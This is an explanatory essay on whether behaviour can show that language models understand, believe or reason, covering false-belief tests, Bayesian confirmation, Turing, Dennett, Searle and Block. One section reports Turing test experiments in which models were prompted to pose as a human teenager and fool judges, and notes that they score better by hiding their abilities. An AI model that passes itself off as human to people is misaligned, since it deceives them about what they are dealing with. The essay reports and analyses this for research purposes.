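# Whether behavioural evidence can confirm mental capacities in language models

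## What it means for behaviour to confirm a mental capacity

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. They now hold conversations, pass professional examinations and prove theorems, and philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether any of this can show that a model understands, believes or reasons. A mental capacity here means an ability such as understanding, believing or reasoning, as distinct from the outputs it helps to produce. An attribution is the judgement that a system has such a capacity. The evidence for an attribution may be behavioural (what the system says or does in response to inputs) or internal (findings about the representations and computations inside it).

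Psychologists have used the false-belief task since the 1980s to test for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. In the task, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks a child where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) notes that language models now pass this task.

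The answer "basket" fits three explanations. The first is that the model tracks what Sally believes, separately from where the marble is. The second is that it has found a shortcut that produces the right answers without the capacity being tested. Retellings of Sally's story are common in the text that models learn from, and a model could have picked up the rule that when someone leaves and an object moves, the answer is the first container. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar choice, between "social-world models" that carry over to new situations and superficial heuristics that do not. The shortcut explanation has some support, since small changes to the story have often made models fail, according to the survey of earlier work in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). Sahin and colleagues also consider a third explanation,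 between the other two, that the model has general-purpose machinery for detecting when a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is a belief, a photograph or a variable in a computer program.

### How a language model comes to give its answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make one. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the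 error. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good replies and then train it to favour the replies that human judges rank highest. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. To generate text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

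This history is consistent with both explanations of the Sally answer. Training preserves whatever internal process lowers the error, and either following Sally's belief or recognising the plot would lower it. Plot recognition is a much more serious alternative for a language model than for a four-year-old, however, because the model's training text includes the psychology literature. More generally, a system trained on human text can reproduce the signs of a capacity whether or not it has the capacity. Philosophers call this the gaming problem.

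A model is most directly able to take a shortcut when its training data contains the test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders can rarely check. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that it is unclear what should count as contamination. Renaming Sally and Anne hardly makes a new test, while a substantially different scenario, in which several agents hold different beliefs, comes closer. They call the question of how much novelty a fair test needs "murky", and people's scores on reasoning tests also depend on what they have met before. Even very good results do not rule out shortcuts. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports results on three versions of the Sally story that were so good they left nothing to analyse, but the versions share one structure,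 and a model might still have reached the answers through spurious correlations.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. They also offer more neutral definitions for readers who may think "knowledge" assumes a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

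Psychologists who study people apply the distinction to both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models apply it "almost exclusively" to successes. These researchers ask whether a model might succeed without having the capacity, but seldom whether it might fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a respectable wish to restrain loose talk about humanlike machines, but they do not think one bias corrects another. Their claim is an impression of the field, not a count of papers, and their examples of misleading failures are more solid.

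Sometimes a model fails a test of a capacity it has because the test also requires another skill. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also measured the probability that the models gave to each sentence. The models often did better on the probability measure, which suggests that the question tested the ability to judge sentences as well as knowledge of grammar. In other cases, a model can't do enough computation before answering, and solves a problem only when it can write out intermediate steps. One internal process can also interfere with another. Small networks that had already formed a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) still did badly on new sums until a later phase of training removed the answers they had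 memorised.

Unequal test conditions can produce the same illusion. One group of researchers found that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. The models did at least as well as the people when the prompt included a few worked examples.

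Such excuses need their own evidence, because a model's defender can always imagine a hidden obstacle. The nested-clause case is persuasive because Lampinen removed the supposed obstacle and the scores went up.

### How much a passed test confirms

In philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Confirmation comes in degrees and is weaker than proof, because in most cases of interest many rival hypotheses are logically compatible with all the available information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) traces this point to David Hume.

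The force of a test result depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how probable the result is if the system has the capacity, divided by how probable it is if the system lacks it:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass, given the capacity) ÷ P(pass, given no capacity)

For a medical test, the same quantity is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and

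odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 confirms the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with a probability of 0.2 that a model can track beliefs, which makes the odds 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a system with this capacity passes the test 90% of the time, and that a system without it relies on a shortcut.

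If the shortcut passes 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. The odds rise to about 0.28 and the probability to about 0.22, so the investigator learns almost nothing from the pass. If the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability rises to about 0.69. The table also shows the effect of a failure, and a case in which even capable systems often fail.

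| Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate with the shortcut | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The capable system is the same in the top two rows, but the rival would do differently on the test, and a score alone doesn't show how the rival would do. This is why it helps to use a discriminating test, one on which rival explanations predict different results. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give an example from a similar story, in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out. Suppose the cupboard doors in the story are now transparent. A model that merely recognises the plot should still answer "blue", whereas one that works out what Maxi can see should answer "green". More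 stories with the original plot would help far less, because a shortcut that works on one of them will work on most of the others.

The bottom row illustrates Millière and Rathkopf's complaint with numbers. When capable systems fail half the time for reasons unrelated to the capacity, a failure lowers the probability that a system has the capacity only to 0.12, whereas a test with fewer such failures would lower it to 0.03. Anyone who treats every failure as proof that a system lacks the capacity is assuming, usually without saying so, that a capable system would rarely fail.

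The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate for language models. Doctors can measure a test's error rates on patients whose illness has already been established by other methods. Researchers have no comparable set of language models that are agreed to have theory of mind, so people who disagree about the starting probability tend to disagree about the likelihoods as well. Experimenters can partly address this by specifying a shortcut, running it on the test and counting how often it passes, but they can't do this for shortcuts nobody has thought of.

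### Evidence, sufficiency and constitution

Disputes about machine minds often run three questions together:

- Is behaviour any evidence for the capacity? It is if the likelihood ratio differs from 1.
- Can behaviour be sufficient evidence? That is, can it ever raise the probability far enough to justify the attribution, with no help from internal evidence?
- Does the capacity consist in the behaviour, so that to behave in the right ways simply is to have it?

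Someone can accept that behaviour is evidence of a mental capacity without accepting that it is sufficient evidence. They might think, for example, that passing a test raises the probability of the capacity only from 0.2 to 0.22. Accepting that behaviour is sufficient evidence also doesn't commit someone to the view that the capacity consists of behaviour. Most people treat a friend's words and winces as ample evidence of pain, but they don't think the words and winces are the pain itself.

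In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) use two imaginary programs to raise the question of what a capacity consists in. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics but gets only 76%, because it ignores air resistance. Two imaginary evaluators, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the programs but rank them differently. Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists at least partly in performance, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence of what is inside a program, and ranks EQUATION higher because its structure captures how distance depends on time.

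More data from the same test would not settle their disagreement, but a different test might narrow it. LOOK-UP cannot answer when given a time that is missing from its table, whereas EQUATION still can. So even someone who thinks understanding consists in performance can prefer EQUATION, provided that performance includes new cases. On that view, the capacity is an open-ended range of behaviour, and any benchmark covers only a sample of it. The score is then evidence about the rest of the range, so the worry about shortcuts applies to Dr Benchmark too.

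### Which capacity, and by what standard

Understanding, belief and reasoning differ from conscious experience, the felt quality of being in pain or seeing red. Grzankowski and colleagues classify belief and desire as metaphysically undemanding. On one well-known account, to believe that the marble is in the basket is to have an internal state with that content which plays the right part in producing behaviour. The account doesn't mention feeling. They classify conscious experience as demanding and urge more caution about attributing it.

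Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, as Chen and colleagues report, and those who think it does sometimes appeal to imagination. A person may know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still gain something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. If that gain is a kind of understanding open only to conscious beings, then no test of a model could confirm it without also confirming consciousness. This argument does not apply to the understanding the person had before seeing the objects.

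Grzankowski and colleagues also use "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mental capacities to language models are correct, and "deflationism" for the view that none are. A single correct attribution, such as one of belief, would therefore refute deflationism and establish inflationism, however many other attributions were incorrect. In practice, most authors argue about one capacity at a time. For instance, Bender and Koller defend deflationism about the understanding of meaning, while Søgaard defends inflationism about it. Neither position implies a view about whether models reason.

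Even a question about a single capacity may be too vague to test. Chen and colleagues recommend the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand. "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither. S might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, or that model together with a web browser or a person who writes its prompts. T might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English. The question also needs a standard for what counts as understanding. Understanding might require certain internal representations, a certain range of successful behaviour, or some mixture, and it might also require the right causal history or conscious experience. Because understanding comes in degrees, researchers also need to specify how much of it they are claiming.

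Their bar exam example shows what happens when the standard is left unstated. A high score helps to license a law graduate because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle new cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored within the top 10% with no experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that a high score indicates in people. The likelihood ratio that makes the exam useful is based on graduates, and it may not hold for a system that can fail to understand law in ways no graduate does.

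The same choices arise over Sally and her marble. T could be this one plot, false beliefs in general, or other people's minds as a whole. The standard could be the range of stories a model gets right, or the presence of an internal state that represents what Sally believes. Suppose a model relies on the general-purpose machinery that Sahin and colleagues consider, and handles an outdated belief the same way it handles an outdated photograph. The model may well meet a standard that requires correct answers across a wide range of stories, but however many it gets right, it does not meet one that requires machinery used only for minds.

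## The case that behaviour can be enough

The view that behaviour can justify crediting a machine with a mind goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because an answer based on how people ordinarily use those words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably do so.

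Turing also considered the objection that a machine could write a sonnet without any thought or feeling behind it. He replied that the same doubt applies to people. The only way to be certain that someone else thinks would be to be that person, and since nobody can manage this, everyone politely assumes that everyone else thinks. Philosophers call the difficulty the problem of other minds. As an argument about machines it runs like this:

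1. Nobody observes another person's beliefs or understanding. People infer them from what the other person says and does.
2. That inference is reasonable.
3. A machine could say and do the same things, at least in writing.
4. Anyone who accepts the inference for the person and refuses it for the machine therefore owes a reason for the difference.

The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever treats people and machines differently, but it doesn't show that any machine thinks. There may also be a good reason to treat them differently, because besides how other people behave, we know that they have bodies and brains like ours. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this gives us more to go on with a person than with a chatbot, but they reply that skin and a circulatory system seem irrelevant, in principle, to having a mind. That is harder to say of the brain, which produces human behaviour.

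In 1992 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that Turing's party game was only a metaphor, and that trickery has nothing to do with the scientific point. He argued that if you had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime, you would not need to see them to conclude that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that had corresponded with you in the same way. *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* describes a similar test, with conversation on any subject for as long as the judge likes. The length of the conversation affects the likelihood ratio, because far fewer shortcuts would work over decades of letters about books, quarrels and a change of job than in five minutes of small talk.

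### The intentional stance

Turing left open what a mind is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, from the 1970s on, developed an account of belief on which the right sort of behaviour is enough because of what belief is. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance assumes that it works as its makers intended, so that an alarm clock will ring at the hour on the dial. The intentional stance goes through these steps:

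1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and what it has been able to find out.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.
5. Compare the prediction with what it does.

In the false-belief task, Sally ought to believe that her marble is still in the basket, and she wants it, so we can predict that she will look there. Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires also works on a chess program. Hardly anyone could predict the program's next move from its electronics, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and that it has noticed the threat to its queen will often guess right.

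Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably across a wide variety of situations really has beliefs. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer can calculate a chair's centre of gravity and use it to predict when the chair will tip over. Nobody would cut the chair open to look for its centre of gravity, because the claim is about how the whole chair behaves. On this view, beliefs are patterns in what a system does. Examining the system's internals may explain how it produces the pattern, but it can't show that the system lacks the beliefs.

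This may seem to let too many things count as having beliefs. Someone could predict, for example, that a lectern will stay where it is because it loves the lecture hall. Dennett answered that the stance adds nothing here, since anybody could already predict that the lectern would stay put, whereas it greatly improves our predictions of the chess program's moves.

A weaker view treats behaviour only as evidence of an inner state, and identifies the belief with that state. The two views may agree about a model today but disagree after a later discovery. Suppose engineers found that nothing inside a model corresponded to Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket, even though the model's behaviour had been predicted well. On the weaker view, this would show that the model doesn't represent what she believes, but Dennett would still say it does as long as the predictions kept succeeding.

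### Attribution by default

Grzankowski and colleagues propose attributing mentality unless something defeats the attribution, a rule that people on either side of that divide could adopt. A system that shows coherence and knowledge over a long conversation gives us a reason to think it has a mind, and that reason holds until a better one overturns it.

They examine two kinds of reason to discount behavioural evidence of a mental capacity. One is that the behaviour fails to generalise. The other is a fact about how the behaviour came about, such as a model's training to predict tokens. They think facts of this second kind usually leave room for a mental explanation as well.

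Failures to generalise are easy to find. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody infers from this that people can't understand questions. The comparison is fair for isolated lapses, and they concede that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capacity. But the rule doesn't specify how many lapses make such a pattern, so two people could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

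Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They attribute undemanding mental states, such as belief and knowledge, to language models more readily than consciousness, partly because many theorists think consciousness requires a richly integrated system with emotional sensitivity and self-awareness. Another reason is that a model's training text is full of people describing their experiences, which could by itself explain why the model reports having experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think a similar explanation explains away a model's apparent reasoning, because predicting the next word of an argument can itself be a reasoning task.

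Modest inflationists also give some weight to how people talk. Biologists have corrected ordinary usage about plants (kelp isn't one), but ordinary usage still helped to settle which natural group the word "plant" picks out. If people readily apply "believe" to language models, then a theory of belief that excludes the models needs some justification. But this usage is only evidence about what the word covers, so it can't show what any particular model can do.

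Defenders of this position claim only that the undemanding account of belief is plausible, not that it is correct. A model that meets its conditions has beliefs in that sense. A critic can reply that this is trivial, since anything has beliefs if "belief" means little enough. Grzankowski and colleagues, who call the undemanding state "F-belief" after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, answer that its conditions are not arbitrary. They argue that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state, which is leaner than human belief and may lack its emotional texture.

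The answer does show that the claim that a model has F-beliefs is not trivial, because it could be false. A model that merely recognises the plot of Sally's story may have no internal state that represents what Sally thinks, and so no F-belief about it. It is less clear that F-belief is mental. A deflationist could accept that models have F-beliefs but insist that real belief needs more, and the answer offers little argument for its claim that F-belief is enough.

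### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a far more ambitious conclusion. They begin with what they regard as a plain observation. When a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Their second premise is that mental capacities come in a network:

- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
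- Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
- Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
- Whatever can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.

In "Going Whole Hog", Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They leave out consciousness, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

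Cappelen and Dever reach a more radical conclusion than any in modest inflationism, but their method does not depend on Dennett's account of belief. They describe it as an argument "from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". Finding Jones holding a knife beside a corpse is strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't weaken it. In the same way, they argue, an imaginary system that talks like a person but has no mind shows only that the evidence could mislead. A sceptic has to name a feature that the imaginary system lacks, show that minds require it, and show that language models lack it too.

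Most of the controversy is about the opening observation, since a sceptic will deny that the model understands anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people recognise capacities long before they have theories of them. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, you get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever add that people are superb at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well above 99%. Hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. A vast number of users judge that language models understand and answer them, so on this argument there is a vast amount of evidence that the models do.

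This record of success comes from a world in which almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. A cashier who has never met a forged banknote may have a perfect record and still accept the first good forgery. A million users don't provide a million independent pieces of evidence either, because if fluent text misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the rest for the same reason. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people detect minds only by detecting other people, since audiences readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like humans. But this readiness doesn't show that people attribute minds correctly.

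The usual counterexample is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. It followed simple rules to produce canned replies, yet people attributed humanlike qualities to it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever answer that it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program replied "this is ridiculous" after just four of its sentences and asked to talk in person. But that request suggests he still took ELIZA for a person. Their distinction between first impressions and considered judgements is a stronger argument. People have used current models for much longer, knowing what they are. Long use does expose a small stock of canned replies, but it is a weaker safeguard against a system that never runs out of suitable replies.

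### Language models in the Turing test

ELIZA was also a contestant in the experiment in which language models first passed a standard Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, a judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges do better with this design than when they see one contestant at a time. In earlier experiments of the same kind, judges had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

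The table shows how often judges chose each system over the real person. If judges couldn't tell a system from a person, it would score about 50%.

| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
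| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt had the model play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The model was told to use some slang, leave out full stops, usually keep messages under five words, and not pretend to know much about the world. All the models were told to convince the judge they were human, and the software delayed their messages to imitate reading and typing.

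With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups. LLaMa did so only among the Prolific workers, though the undergraduates couldn't reliably tell it from a person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The network was the same in both conditions, and a page of advice about punctuation and slang is very unlikely to have doubled its understanding, so something else must have doubled its score.

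Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and the judges' tactics support this conclusion. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A contestant's lack of knowledge was one of the most accurate reasons judges gave for calling it human, so a capable machine does better if it hides what it can do.

A rough calculation shows that a single win is weak evidence of understanding. Suppose that GPT-4.5 understands the conversation and ELIZA does not. Without the persona, their win rates were 36% and 23%, so the likelihood ratio of one win is about 1.6. If we used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.5, the ratio would be slightly below 1, and a win would count slightly against understanding.

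Many judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than the particular person it is up against. That is plausible, but they didn't give ELIZA a persona with slang and short messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of following the conversation. The typical game also lasted only about four minutes and eight messages, far short of Harnad's lifetime of letters.

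### Why the same behaviour can count for less in a machine

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, write about consciousness, but they present their reasoning as applying to any hidden mental process. Scientists never observe such processes directly. They infer them, in people as much as in machines, because the processes explain behaviour. Theories about the computations behind a capacity also came from human behaviour. Palminteri and Wu argue that it would therefore be odd to refuse to attribute the capacity to a machine until someone finds those computations inside it.

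Their principle is that we should attribute a mental process when it helps to explain and predict a system's behaviour. They express the inference with Bayes' theorem, this time in probabilities instead of odds, with C for the process and B for the behaviour:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) ÷ P(B)

P(C) is the probability that the system has the process before anyone considers the behaviour. For consciousness in another person it is effectively 1, which is why a flicker of an eye can be enough evidence that a paralysed patient is conscious. It is lower for a mollusc, and low for a language model, which is physically very unlike any creature known to be conscious. P(B) is the probability of the behaviour whether or not the process is present. Before language models, only conscious beings conversed fluently, so fluent conversation from a new kind of system would have been strong evidence of consciousness.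 Training on human text now routinely produces such conversation, so P(B) is higher and the same behaviour is weaker evidence.

This provides the kind of reason that the argument from other minds requires. The same rule of inference applies to people and machines, but it can lead to different conclusions from the same words because the starting probabilities and rival explanations differ. The calculation also accounts for the gaming problem, because P(B) includes the chance that training alone would produce the behaviour.

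Palminteri and Wu judge that current language models are very likely not conscious. They mention that the models start each conversation afresh, can impersonate any number of characters, have no body and do not integrate several senses. Several of these are facts about how the systems work rather than test results. On this view, behaviour can be enough, but only together with much background knowledge and an explicit hypothesis about the process that explains it.

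### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a comment published in *Nature* early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks applied the argument from other minds to general intelligence. Johnson, in the University of California's account of their argument, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his colleagues judged that the leading models had already met the first two, though most people don't meet both. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a human kind of mind, or a body that moves. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less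 intelligent for it.

Some critics objected to the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", as if the two were the same. Daniel Story, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noted that the four authors define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but discount the tasks that involve moving a body. The definition affects how much is left to infer from good results, as it did for Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode.

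In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people because the known workings of a language model already explain what it does, whereas nobody has an alternative explanation of human behaviour. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. But Cappelen and Dever's example of Jones and the knife shows that someone can treat behaviour as strong evidence without accepting functionalism.

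The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same Daily Nous discussion, attacked the inference more directly. He mentioned the old objection that an enormous look-up table could produce all the right replies, then compared judging minds with shopping for fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and a shopper who checked more carefully would not be biased. Likewise, knowing that a person wrote some text without help from a phone is relevant to whether the text shows intelligence.

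Maudlin gives much the same reason as Palminteri and Wu for treating machines differently. This reason counts most against casual impressions. An investigator who suspects mimicry can set a task that mimicry would get wrong, just as a shopper who suspects that an apple is wax can taste it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, go further and hold that similar behaviour provides no insight into the process behind it. They point out that pigeons have learned to sort photographs by whether they contain people, including photographs the birds had never seen, and that this doesn't show that pigeons reason flexibly. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back and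 explain why, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

This experiment supports their conclusion less than they suppose. The researchers found the difference by comparing confidence and stated reasons as well as verdicts, all of which are behaviour. The experiment therefore supports richer behavioural tests, which a defender of the pen-pal argument would want anyway.

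## The case that behaviour alone is never enough

Some philosophers hold that no test of behaviour, however rich, could justify attributing a mind to a machine. The best-known argument for this view is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepted such programs as tools for studying the mind, but rejected the claim, which he called strong AI, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the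 story.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols he receives, and they identify the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside are handing in stories and questions, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. The argument runs as follows:

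1. The person in the room carries out every step of the program and gives perfect answers.
2. That person understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running the program, even with perfect answers, is not enough for understanding Chinese.

If Searle's argument works, it applies to every program, because a person could in principle follow the rules of any of them. It would show only that nothing can understand purely because it runs the right program, not that machines can't think. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and he accepted that people might build an artefact with the same causal powers, perhaps from different materials.

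The argument also allows behaviour to count as evidence. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be rational "and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states until we had a reason not to. Grzankowski and colleagues propose a similar rule, which is to attribute mentality unless something defeats the attribution, but they disagree with Searle about what defeats it. For Searle, learning that a formal program produces the behaviour is enough. This is also why he answered the problem of other minds so briefly. He thought the issue was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, rather than how we know that they do.

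The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

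A defender can reply that his head now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to believe the Chinese subsystem understands is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also worried that the same reasoning would attribute understanding to the stomach, since it too can be described as processing information.

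Searle was right that the systems reply offers no independent evidence of understanding. But his answer to it assumes that the person would know about any understanding inside him. Someone could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and produce strong moves without knowing that the numbers represented a chess position. It is debatable whether anything in that case understands chess, and the person's ignorance doesn't settle the question.

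In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that Searle's Chinese room story persuades people because they picture a fixed rulebook that somebody wrote in advance. In such a book, the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation. A language model instead acquires its parameters (the strengths of its connections) through training, and related words come to have related internal representations. Kim claims that this difference removes much of the intuitive support for applying Searle's conclusion to current systems, but not that it refutes the conclusion.

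Searle could reply that a person could also do a neural network's arithmetic, which is true in principle. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At one operation a second, a person would take about 25,000 years to produce a single token. That person would presumably still understand no Chinese, so the second step of the argument still holds. Searle's answer to the systems reply is harder to defend, because it depends on judging what would happen in the mind of someone who had memorised 405 billion numbers, and nobody has reliable intuitions about that.

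### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine whose workings leave much less room for dispute. He wanted to test the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined building the machine like this:

1. Take every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because only so many strings of letters can be typed in that time.
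2. A large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The machine stores all of these conversations.
4. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types the next sentence.
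5. After each further remark, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far and continues in the same way.

Block's machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, yet he concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

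Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. His argument requires only that some kinds of processing, such as the machine's, don't count as intelligent, so a being need not work as people do to be intelligent. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently.

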